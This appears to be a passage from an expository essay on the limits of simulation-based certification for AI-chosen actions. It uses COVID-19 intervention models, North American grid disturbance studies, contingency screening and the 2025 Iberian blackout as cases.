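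More data have not solved the problem. In *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Germany's official evaluation, which covered 16 states over 18 months. The official model explained 83 per cent of the variation in R, but its confidence intervals were too narrow because it treated each day's error as independent of the previous day's, when errors persisted from one day to the next.

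The German states had also introduced many measures at almost the same time. The variance inflation factor, a statistic that quantifies this overlap, exceeded 100 for some measures, which made the standard errors of their estimated effects more than ten times as large as they would have been if the measures had varied independently. After applying nine alternative methods, Müller and colleagues could confidently link only a few measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, to changes in R, and even those effects were very uncertain.

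They also tested the methods on artificial data with known effects, and three of the nine methods didn't recover those effects correctly. This is useful verification, but nobody can validate the methods the same way for Germany, because nobody knows the true effects there.

Some estimates are more robust. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* estimated that night-time curfews in Europe's second wave reduced transmission by 13 per cent, with an interval of 6 to 20. Its researchers repeated their analysis under 86 different conditions and argued that estimates highly sensitive to such changes should not guide policy. By that standard, much of the literature is useless for certification. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reports that many modelling studies didn't even give a numerical effect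 with a confidence interval.

### When people respond to the prediction

A published epidemic forecast can change the epidemic because people react to it, whereas the insulin simulator's predictions don't change how a body absorbs glucose. Suppose a hospital would admit 1,000 patients next month if nobody published a forecast, and a forecast of F admissions makes people careful enough to prevent F/2 of them. The hospital then admits 1,000 − F/2 patients. A forecast of 1,000 leads to 500 admissions and looks badly wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 667, and the forecaster can't find it without knowing how strongly people will react.

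Sometimes no single forecast can come true, because the government responds to it. Suppose there will be 300 admissions with a lockdown and 1,000 without one, and the government will impose a lockdown if the forecast is 800 or more. Any forecast of at least 800 will then be too high, because it causes a lockdown, and any lower forecast will be too low. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both numbers, but only the one for the policy the government chooses can be checked.

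Report 9 is a real example of this. Ferguson and colleagues predicted 510,000 deaths if no measures were taken and nobody changed their behaviour. They called that scenario unlikely, and their prediction helped to make it even less likely. Because the scenario did not happen, the much lower number of deaths in the first wave neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

People also respond to the policy itself, and their response can change over time. In CovidSim, half of households comply with quarantine, whether it is their first or their fifth. Report 9 considered switching social distancing on and off for two years and warned that no country had tried anything so disruptive for so long.

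### If an AI system chose the policy

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs thousands of attempts, so it has to learn epidemic policy mostly in a simulator. As with the insulin-dosing AI, good results in that simulator would show only that its policy works in the simulated epidemic.

Report 9's figures show that the best action can depend on which outcome is to be minimised. One package combined isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s for about three months. With an initial R of 2.4 and early action, the model predicted that this would reduce peak demand for intensive care beds by 67 per cent and deaths by 49 per cent. Closing schools as well raised the reduction in peak demand to 69 per cent but lowered the reduction in deaths to 29 per cent. An AI system choosing between these two packages would close schools if told to minimise peak demand,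 but keep them open if told to minimise deaths. The model predicted about 100,000 more deaths with schools closed.

Rice and colleagues traced the extra deaths to the end of the restrictions. Closing schools leaves more young people without immunity, so a later wave spreads among them and reaches the elderly once their protection has ended. The result depends on the restrictions being lifted on schedule and no vaccine being available. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, which made postponing infections far more valuable. An AI system that had correctly minimised deaths in the model would have had no reason to wait for a vaccine, because the model did not include one.

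Searching through thousands of policies makes this worse, because the search tends to select policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If compliance never declines in the simulator, a schedule that opens and shuts schools every week may score very well, and the system will find it. Data from past epidemics would not show how families respond to such a schedule.

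A model's ranking of policies can be more reliable than its predictions of their effects. Report 9 found that the relative effectiveness of its policies hardly changed as R varied between 2.0 and 2.6, though the predicted number of deaths changed a great deal. An AI system could reasonably use such a model to suggest policies, but to certify one, a regulator also needs to know how many deaths to expect.

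A runtime monitor could help, but only when the epidemic is growing slowly. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that a measure takes two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. In early March 2020, UK cases may have been doubling every three days. At that rate, cases multiply by 25 in two weeks and by 128 in three, so the warning would arrive far too late. If cases double once a month, they grow by only 40 to 60 per cent before the warning, and the government can still reverse its decision.

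The easiest proposal to certify would therefore be a small, reversible change made while infections are low, such as reopening schools in some districts before others. If officials chose the order at random, the districts still waiting to reopen schools would show roughly what would have happened without the change. Infections that cross district borders would make the comparison less accurate, but it would be based on observation and not only on a model.

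## Grid models that failed to reproduce real disturbances

After several large disturbances in North America, engineers entered the recorded sequence of faults and disconnections into grid simulations, and the simulated voltages and power flows did not match the ones that instruments had recorded. There are still good reasons to think, as Ammann does, that electrical grids suit guaranteed safe AI. The physics of wires and generators is well tested, and publishing a forecast doesn't change how a transformer works. Replaying a disturbance also lets engineers check a grid model in a way that epidemic modellers can't.

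### What a dynamic simulation computes

A dynamic simulation calculates what a grid does in the seconds after something goes wrong. In a conventional power station, a turbine drives a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a grid normally turn in step. In the simplest model, the speed ω of each rotor follows

M × dω/dt = P(turbine) − P(grid),

where M is the rotor's inertia, P(turbine) is the power that the turbine supplies and P(grid) is the power that the grid draws. If another power station disconnects, P(grid) rises at once and the rotor slows down. A controller called a governor then admits more steam or water, which raises P(turbine). The program calculates the flows through the network, updates every rotor's speed and repeats this for the next fraction of a second. Further equations describe voltage controls, customers' demand and relays, the devices that disconnect faulty or overloaded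 equipment.

Generators at opposite ends of a long line can swing against each other like weights joined by a spring, so power surges back and forth along it. Normally the swings shrink, which engineers call damping. If they grow, relays eventually disconnect the line.

Most studies of a whole grid use a phasor model. The voltage on a North American line is a wave that repeats 60 times a second:

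v(t) = A cos(2π × 60t + φ).

A phasor model assumes that the wave keeps this shape and tracks only its size A and timing φ. The usual version also assumes that the line's three conductors, or phases, carry matching waves, so it tracks only one. An electromagnetic-transient (EMT) model calculates the full wave v(t) on each phase, including any distortion.

The phasor model needs much less computation because it can advance in steps of about 4 milliseconds, while an EMT model might need steps of 50 microseconds. Simulating 90 seconds takes about 22,000 phasor steps or 1.8 million EMT steps, so engineers usually apply EMT models to only part of a grid. The phasor model is adequate for heavy rotors, which can't change speed much within one wave. But solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect through inverters, which are software-controlled power electronics that can shut down within a fraction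 of a wave.

### The western outage of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California. At 15:42 a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW) sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, some of which carried up to 115 per cent of their thermal rating. Five minutes later, a faulty relay disconnected a second line, a third sagged into a tree, and 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect because their protection malfunctioned.

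Power on the lines to California started to swing about once every four seconds. The lines disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary generator did, and the western grid broke into four pieces. About 7.5 million customers lost power.

*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes how engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, simulated these events. They first used western utilities' standard planning model, which combined data from each utility. In that simulation the swings died out, the voltage did not decline, and the frequency dropped only 60 per cent as much as recorded after the McNary failures. An operator who consulted the model that afternoon would have concluded that the grid was stable.

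The engineers made five changes:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line to Los Angeles with a detailed one. The real line's controls had reached their limits and made the swings worse.
2. They added the automatic control that raises the output of selected power stations when supply falls short.
3. They stopped the large steam turbines from raising their output immediately, because real boilers can take minutes to respond.
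4. They added the slower voltage controls at hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River.
5. They replaced a simple formula for demand with a mixture that included electric motors, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that day.

Four of these changes added or replaced equations, so they corrected structural error. Modellers had left out the equations for automatic generation control because it normally acts too slowly to matter in a dynamic simulation, but this disturbance lasted long enough for it to push more power onto lines already under strain.

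The repaired model matched the recordings well. Kosterev and colleagues reported the damping as a percentage, which can be converted into growth per swing. With a damping ratio of ζ, each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) times as large as the one before, so the swings grow when ζ is negative.

| Stage | Recorded swings | Swings in the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Every 3.8 seconds, constant size | Every 4.0 seconds, constant size |
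| After other plants raised their output | Every 4.1 seconds, each 18% larger | Every 4.2 seconds, each 18% larger |
| Just before the break-up | Every 4.6 seconds, each 62% larger | Every 4.8 seconds, each 49% larger |

This explains one event well, but the engineers already knew the outcome. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still had more damping than the real ones, so Kosterev and colleagues altered the demand model to improve the match. A different mix of motors and other equipment might have matched the event equally well but predicted a different result for a cold January evening. Only another disturbance could test the altered model. Western utilities used the changes on an interim basis when deciding how much power their lines could safely carry.

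The outage also led to better testing. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the western grid's reliability council began to require baseline performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models. Such tests work well for a machine whose behaviour changes little between them, but are less useful for a plant whose behaviour can change when its owner installs new software.

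### From a short circuit to a missing solar plant

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large power grids and investigates major disturbances. Since 2016 it has repeatedly found that solar and wind plants reduced their output after a fault elsewhere on the grid. These plants, called inverter-based resources because they connect through inverters, are supposed to "ride through" a brief fault, which means staying connected and returning to normal output once relays have isolated the fault.

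In June 2022, an equipment failure at a conventional power station near Odessa, in west Texas, caused a short circuit. Relays isolated the fault in a small fraction of a second, but by then solar plants elsewhere in the region had begun to cut their output. The event involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based resources, according to *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers. The models of these resources and the earlier reliability studies had not adequately represented how the resources would respond to a fault.

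A short circuit briefly lowers the voltage and can shift the timing of the voltage wave. If the wave moves forward by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle, that cycle lasts 15.7 milliseconds instead of 16.7. An inverter that calculates frequency from the length of that cycle gets 63.5 hertz, although every rotor on the grid is still turning at close to 60. If the inverter's software is set to disconnect the plant instantly above 62 hertz, this measurement error takes the plant offline. A phasor model that takes the frequency from the rotors or smooths it over several cycles would show the plant staying connected.

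Inverters can also disconnect because of high voltage, high current or a problem on their direct-current side, and plants in the same event may disconnect for different reasons. An EMT model can reproduce the distorted wave, but it predicts the disconnection only if it also includes the measuring method and limit that the inverter actually uses.

### Fifteen thousand megawatts

In an April report on the quality of plant models, NERC (2025) counted ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totaled nearly 15,000 MW, about two-thirds of it from events between 2020 and 2024. *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (NERC, 2025), published the following month, gives the total as "more than 15,000 MW". Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC's own studies could not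 replicate them afterwards.

The second failure is more serious. A planning study can miss an event because nobody thought to simulate that fault, which is scenario uncertainty. But if investigators know where the fault was and how long it lasted, and the simulation still shows the plants running, the error is in the model.

Neither finding shows how often the models are wrong. Lines short-circuit often, usually without any large loss of generation, and NERC's list contains only events that went badly. Estimating a failure rate would also require counting the faults that plants rode through as predicted. Recent experience in Texas is somewhat better. *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, report that it saw no ride-through failure as large as 500 MW in 2025. This may be because plants were repaired, or because no severe fault happened where it could have caused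 such a failure. Some plants still measured frequency incorrectly during faults.

### The settings in the field and the settings in the model

For the April report, NERC asked plant owners for the settings installed at their sites and for the models they had given to grid planners. So few replied at first that NERC extended the deadline by two months. Many owners didn't have the information readily available, and several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms.

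NERC then compared the reported settings with the owners' model files and with the models of the whole interconnected grid, using data from 150 plants. The table gives the share of values that matched.

| Setting | Site and owner's model file | Site and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
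| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 35% |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 52% | 37% |

The low-voltage setting matters because it determines when a plant changes the current it supplies during a fault. The owners' typed descriptions of their models matched their model files for 93 per cent of these values, so a planner comparing the two would have found few discrepancies. But only 38 per cent of the values in the files matched the settings reported from the site.

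These percentages don't measure how far apart the values were, and some of the differences may be harmless. The site values also came from owners' reports, so a consultant's typing error in NERC's form would appear as a mismatch that doesn't exist at the plant. But an owner who can't report a setting correctly probably can't supply a correct model either.

NERC also found that 66 per cent of the protection settings that owners reported did not use the inverter's full capability. For example, an inverter that can tolerate voltage 20 per cent above normal might be set to disconnect at 10 per cent. One plant has several settings, so the share of plants affected may differ. This is more a weakness in the equipment's configuration than an error in a model, because a model that included the stricter limit would correctly predict the disconnection. An earlier survey by NERC (2023) found about 5,200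 MW of plants with protection settings inside the "no trip zone", the range of voltages and frequencies in which a NERC standard is meant to keep plants connected.

Planners often lack the most informative models. Federal rules call for both a standard model from a shared library and one from the manufacturer, but only 7 per cent of owners submit both, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because five manufacturers supplied 83 per cent of the surveyed capacity. A mistake in one manufacturer's software or model could affect plants across the continent in the same way.

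### The 2025 alert and Order 901

NERC's Level 3 alerts, which need approval from its board, list actions that it considers essential. In the alert issued on 20 May 2025, NERC asked grid companies to publish specific performance requirements for inverter-based resources, check models against measurements of the real equipment, and review plants already in operation. It also asked owners to confirm that the installed equipment matched what planners had studied, and to update the model before changing a plant's software.

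Companies had to answer NERC's questions by 18 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions themselves. The form asked when they would make the improvements, and one possible answer was "No Plans to Update". NERC was to send an anonymised summary of the answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid. In February 2026, ERCOT said that Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, would follow up on the responses from planners and owners.

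Binding rules have come more slowly. In October 2023 FERC issued Order 901, *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023). It directed NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance, and to submit them all by 4 November 2026.

FERC had approved all three performance standards by July 2025, including one that requires plants to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) reports that FERC approved the five standards on data and models on 19 February 2026. Under one of these, MOD-033-3, the organisations that plan the grid compare measurements from a real disturbance with a simulation of it. Under another, MOD-026-2, a plant's owner has to correct the problems that planners find in its model, as NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives*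 (2025) explains.

This legally requires something close to the procedure that Kosterev and colleagues followed in the 1990s. It should remove many of the mismatches in the table, but only gradually, because companies get time to comply after FERC approves a standard. If a plant has experienced only mild faults, its model can pass every comparison and still contain the wrong limit for a severe one.

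The last set of standards, on planning and operational studies, was still being drafted in February 2026, with a target of 19 March for publishing a first version (Henry, 2026, *February 2026 NERC Updates*). A separate proposal on EMT modelling failed its first industry ballot in late 2025 (ERCOT, 2025, *IBRWG NERC Activities Update*). So the industry has rules for comparing models with disturbances, but it has had more trouble agreeing on the detailed models that those comparisons may show it needs.

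### What better data can fix

Most of the errors that NERC's survey found can be reduced. Someone can read a voltage limit from an inverter and type it into a model, and a manufacturer can supply a model that contains its real control software. Neither requires a scientific advance. Planners could also run EMT simulations of the areas with the most inverters if they had enough staff and computing power.

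Software changes are harder to deal with. Suppose a grid has 500 inverter-based plants, each plant gets new software every two years on average, and its model is updated three months later. At any moment, about 60 plants will have an outdated model. Requiring a new model before each software update, as the 2025 alert recommends, would shorten the delay. But the alert also warns that an update can unintentionally reset controls to their factory values, so someone has to read the settings again afterward.

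Planners will still have incomplete data on small plants. NERC has proposed extending some of its standards to plants of about 20 MW, well below the usual threshold, and TRC's *FERC Approves Milestone 3 Grid Reliability Standards for Renewable Energy IBRs* (2026) explains that planners will also collect combined data on smaller ones, such as rooftop solar. Combined data can show that a town has 40 MW of rooftop panels, but not which of several thousand inverters will disconnect at a particular voltage.

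Models of customers' demand have had the same problem for longer. In slides published by NASPI (2013), an organisation for sharing grid measurements, Kosterev wrote that engineers can adjust load models until they reproduce past events, but that such models can predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". Nobody knows exactly how many air conditioners are running when a fault occurs, and their response can depend on the point in the voltage wave at which the fault starts. More recordings would narrow the range of likely responses but would not identify which one will follow a particular fault.

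Large data centres have made this worse, because one site can use as much power as a city and switch to its own backup supply within seconds. The sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much power, which raises its frequency and voltage. MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* describes a disturbance in July 2024 after which several data centres disconnected and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected, removing 3,800 MW of demand. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator.

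The rules for these customers are at an earlier stage than those for solar plants. FERC ordered mandatory standards in July 2026, and the draft that passed its final industry ballot in October covers computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Until such standards take effect and produce some years of recordings, planners will know less about how a new data centre responds to a fault than about how a solar plant does.

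A regulator can avoid some of these errors by relying less on the model. A grid can't lose more solar output than its plants are producing, so an operator could assume that every solar plant within reach of a fault will disconnect, and approve a switching plan only if the grid would survive that. The operator would no longer need an accurate model of each inverter, but would have to keep more generation in reserve and would still need to know how far the effects of a fault can spread. The same approach works for data centres if the operator assumes that all the connected load will be lost. A limit based on the largest loss so far is much less safe. A limit based on the 1,500 MW lost in 2024 would have covered only about 40 per cent of what went offline two years later.

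## Checking a grid action in simulation, and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Grid operators were checking actions on a model long before anyone proposed doing so for AI systems. Before they take a line out of service, they simulate the change and go ahead only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. The main test is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call each loss a contingency.

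### How operators screen an action

The check starts with state estimation. A control room receives thousands of meter readings, some of them late, missing or wrong. The estimator looks for the state *x* of the grid (the size and timing of the voltage wave at every substation) that best fits all of them, usually by minimising

Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²,

where *z*ᵢ is a reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the reading that state *x* would produce, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error.

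The next step is a power-flow calculation. The simplest version gives the power flowing from substation *i* to substation *j* as (θᵢ − θⱼ)/*x*ᵢⱼ, where θ is the timing of the voltage wave at each end and *x*ᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Power therefore divides between parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance.

The program then removes one component from the model, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with their limits. It puts the component back and repeats this for the next one on the list. Such tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry.

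A grid with three substations, A, B and C, shows why the last step matters. A power station at A produces 150 MW, and a city at C uses all of it. One line runs from A to C, two parallel lines run from A to B, and one line runs from B to C. All four lines have a reactance of 1. The A–C and B–C lines can each carry 160 MW, but each A–B line can carry only 100 MW.

Two parallel lines have half the reactance of one, so the route through B has a reactance of 1.5. The direct line carries 90 MW and the route through B carries 60 MW, with 30 MW on each A–B line. Lines this lightly loaded tend to raise the voltage. Suppose the voltage is already high, and somebody proposes disconnecting one of the A–B lines to lower it. The route through B would then have a reactance of 2, so the direct line would carry 100 MW and the route through B 50 MW.

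| Line lost after the switching | A–C (limit 160) | A–B (limit 100) | B–C (limit 160) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | Pass |
| A–C | – | 150 | 150 | Fail |
| Remaining A–B line | 150 | – | 0 | Pass |
| B–C | 150 | 0 | – | Pass |

No line is overloaded after the switching, but losing the direct line would push 150 MW through the remaining A–B line, which is built for 100 MW. With both A–B lines in service, each would have carried 75 MW. The operator should refuse the request, or first reduce the power that has to travel from A to C.

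Testing one loss at a time keeps the work manageable, since a grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 calculations, while testing every pair would take about 50 million. But the N-1 rule doesn't measure the risk. Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, each of which fails independently once a year on average. The chance that two or more fail in any given hour is about 0.6 per cent. Most of those pairs would be too far apart to matter, but a regulator who wanted a limit of one in a million would have to find the pairs that matter.

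### Where an AI system's proposal would enter

An AI system could submit the same request, and the operator's program would apply it to the latest state estimate and produce the same table. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the world model is the network model and the state estimate, the specification is that no listed loss pushes anything over its limit, and the verifier is the contingency program. The check does not depend on how the AI system arrived at the request. The approval should expire when the next state estimate arrives, since demand and generation will have changed by then.

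The loop needs wider margins for AI proposals than for human ones, because an AI system that searches for the cheapest plan tends to find plans that go right up to the limits. If the estimated flow on a line after the worst contingency is 99 MW and the limit is 100 MW, a 2 per cent error in the estimate could hide an overload.

Most research on AI-chosen switching grew out of a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, in which programs operated a simulated grid for several days in five-minute steps. The organisers tested the programs on ten secret scenarios, and those that had learned by trial and error did best. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), that grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, and the 2020 contests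 used a grid with 59 lines and 22 generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that AI systems became more robust when trained against a program that attacks the grid by disconnecting lines.

Most of the research still uses small grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts the method of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead by simulating possible moves, and tests it on a grid with 14 substations. It uses 1,004 simulated scenarios of four weeks each and holds back a tenth of them for testing. By the 3/*n* rule, a program that got through all 100 or so test scenarios without a blackout could still fail in up to 3 per cent of such four-week periods, even in the simulator it was trained in.

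Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They proved limits on what a neural network can do when it chooses how much each power station should generate. A small example shows how such a proof works. A city needs *d* MW, imports what it can over a line with a limit of 100 MW, and has a local power station for the rest. A network with a single neuron sets the local station's output to

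*g* = max(0, 0.9*d* − 84).

When the neuron is off, the line carries *d*, which is at most 93.3 MW and therefore below the limit. When the neuron is on, the line carries *d* − *g* = 0.1*d* + 84, which reaches 99 MW at a demand of 150 MW. Together, these cases prove that the line is never overloaded at any demand up to 150 MW, including values that nobody tested. At a demand above 160 MW, the same network overloads the line.

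A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The neurons can be written as constraints in an optimisation problem, so that a solver can search for the demand that causes the worst overload and rule out most combinations without trying them. For grids with up to 300 substations, the worst violation could be about ten times as large as any that conventional sampling had found, which is a strong reason to prefer proof to testing.

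The proof assumes that demand stays within the stated range, that the simple flow equation is accurate enough, and that every power station follows its instructions. The contingency check avoids the first assumption because it uses the latest state estimate, but it still relies on its flow equations and on the equipment behaving as modelled. It also assumes that one loss will not cause another, which was false in the Iberian blackout.

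### Twenty-seven seconds in April

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's presentation of that report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, caused by overvoltage.

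Besides the power that customers use, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work. Too much of it in one area raises the voltage, so some equipment has to absorb it. Large conventional power stations in Spain had to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Most wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant cuts its output, it absorbs less and the voltage rises.

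| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation develops between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
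| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The operators brought both oscillations under control. They cut exports and, according to *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026), connected 11 lines. But these measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

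*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the 500 MW reduction at 12:32 cut reactive power absorption by about 100 megavars (Mvar). The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 Mvar. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected.

Emergency systems in both countries then cut off customers automatically, as designed. These systems were meant mainly for shortages of generation, but cutting demand also raises the voltage.

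### What the security studies assumed

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, decides each day which conventional power stations must run to control voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that it made the usual calculations for 28 April, "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. The panel's findings contradict that assumption in several ways.

Several large conventional generators matched their required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how fast generators had to respond and set no penalty for falling short. The panel did not determine whether anyone had broken the rules. Many plants also had protection settings that disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief rise in voltage. Rooftop solar systems, which the operators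 could not monitor or control, also disconnected.

The model also gave voltages for the wrong place. A contingency program checks the voltage on the transmission grid, while a plant's relay often measures it on the other side of a transformer. The ratio between the two voltages depends on the transformer's tap, a setting that typically takes 30 seconds or more to change. For example, a tap might be set to give a plant 220 kilovolts (kV) when the grid is at 385 kV. If the grid rises to 418 kV before the tap moves, the plant gets 239 kV. A relay set to trip at 238 kV then disconnects the plant, even though the grid is still below the 435 kV that was allowed in Spain.

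Something like this probably happened near Granada. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the grid voltage there as just under 418 kV when the transformer disconnected, and infers that the tap had not adjusted quickly enough. Earlier, between 11:04 and 11:09, two railway transformers in Zaragoza had disconnected while the grid voltage was within its limits, and Red Eléctrica suspects the same cause. A runtime monitor that detected equipment disconnecting at permitted voltages could have raised an alarm about 84 minutes before the collapse. The operators decided to start another gas plant after the second oscillation, but the one they chose needed 90 minutes to start.

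### Simulations after the event

The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia from spinning rotors would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Rouco and two colleagues reconstructed the grid as it stood at 12:30 and disconnected renewable generation in the south-west step by step until the voltage rose uncontrollably. At one substation near Seville, this happened after 1,268 MW had been disconnected. The three main disconnections they considered totalled 1,635 MW, so their model predicts a collapse.

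They then simulated the grid with the power stations that ran two days later, including five gas units in Andalusia, and the margin rose to 2,758 MW. Without the line and reactor switching between 12:00 and 12:30, the margin would have been 2,964 MW, though the oscillations might have continued. Two electricity companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the work, and both own conventional power stations whose performance is in dispute. But the results agree with the panel's on the main point, that the grid had too little voltage control.

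All these simulations share a weakness with the repaired 1996 model, because the engineers already knew the outcome when they ran them. The evidence was also incomplete. The panel could not determine why some plants had disconnected, because the owners had no fault recordings, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026). Some existing recordings had timestamps too inaccurate to establish the order of events.

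### Valid and still useless

According to Red Eléctrica's report, the grid fully complied with operating procedures at noon. EPRI, whose review Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for, says nobody has documented which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. But a standard contingency program, if used for certification, would very likely have passed the loss of the Granada transformer. After the transformer actually disconnected, the voltage there rose to 424 kV, still 11 kV below the limit, and no other large plant disconnected for 19 seconds.

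So the certificate would have been valid as a calculation that voltages and flows would settle within their limits after any single loss. But the N-1 rule is meant to keep one loss from becoming a blackout, and the certificate would have been useless for that because the program did not represent the relays that disconnected more equipment at permitted voltages. This omission is a structural error, so running the same program every ten seconds would not have removed it.

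It would also have gone out of date because, by EPRI's count, more than a hundred manual switching actions affected voltage control that morning. If an AI system had proposed connecting the same 11 lines, every request would probably have been approved. In the three-substation example, too, connecting the second A–B line makes the contingency test easier to pass while raising the voltage.

Red Eléctrica argues instead that the circumstances went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. Its report numbers the failures from N-1 up to N-12, including the two oscillations, the conventional generators' poor performance and a series of "inappropriate" disconnections. But the report also describes how each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others. Most of the later failures on the list were therefore consequences of earlier ones, so the twelve can't be treated as independent. If they had been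 independent, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, all twelve would have coincided once in 10²⁴ tries, and nobody could reasonably have prepared for that.

Red Eléctrica's complaint about the plants is stronger. An operator can't inspect every relay in the country, and it had proposed that renewable plants control voltage too, but was still waiting for the regulator's approval, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A Spanish government committee nevertheless assigned much of the responsibility to Red Eléctrica for planning the wrong mix of power stations. The company disputes this (Industrial News, *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*), and a year later it was still denying any failure or non-compliance (apd.cat, *Red Eléctrica denies failures in the blackout*, 2026). A certificate has to describe the plants as they are,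 including those that break the rules, whoever is right about blame.

As in Spain, a single loss had unexpected consequences in the Czech Republic in 2025. On 4 July, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line, and generation then dropped unexpectedly. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) explains that this drop led to growing overloads within a couple of minutes. A check that simulated only the loss of the line would have missed these overloads.

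### Certifying only what the data support

Albustami and Taha propose a check designed for cascades like Spain's. For each possible event, the check calculates the voltage at every relay over the next few seconds and compares the rise with the relay's remaining margin. If the trip setting or the tap position is uncertain, it uses the worst value in the possible range. If that leaves no margin, it reports that the data are insufficient rather than declaring the plant safe.

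In tests on four benchmark grids and a 2,000-substation grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' time window. It never declared a plant safe that then disconnected within that window. The tests compared the method with a more detailed simulation, so they are closer to verification than to validation, and the researchers designed it after learning from the blackout what to look for. A verifier should refuse to certify a plant with unknown settings, but in Spain that morning so many relay voltages were unmeasured and so many settings were wrong that the method might have had to refuse a large part of the south-west.

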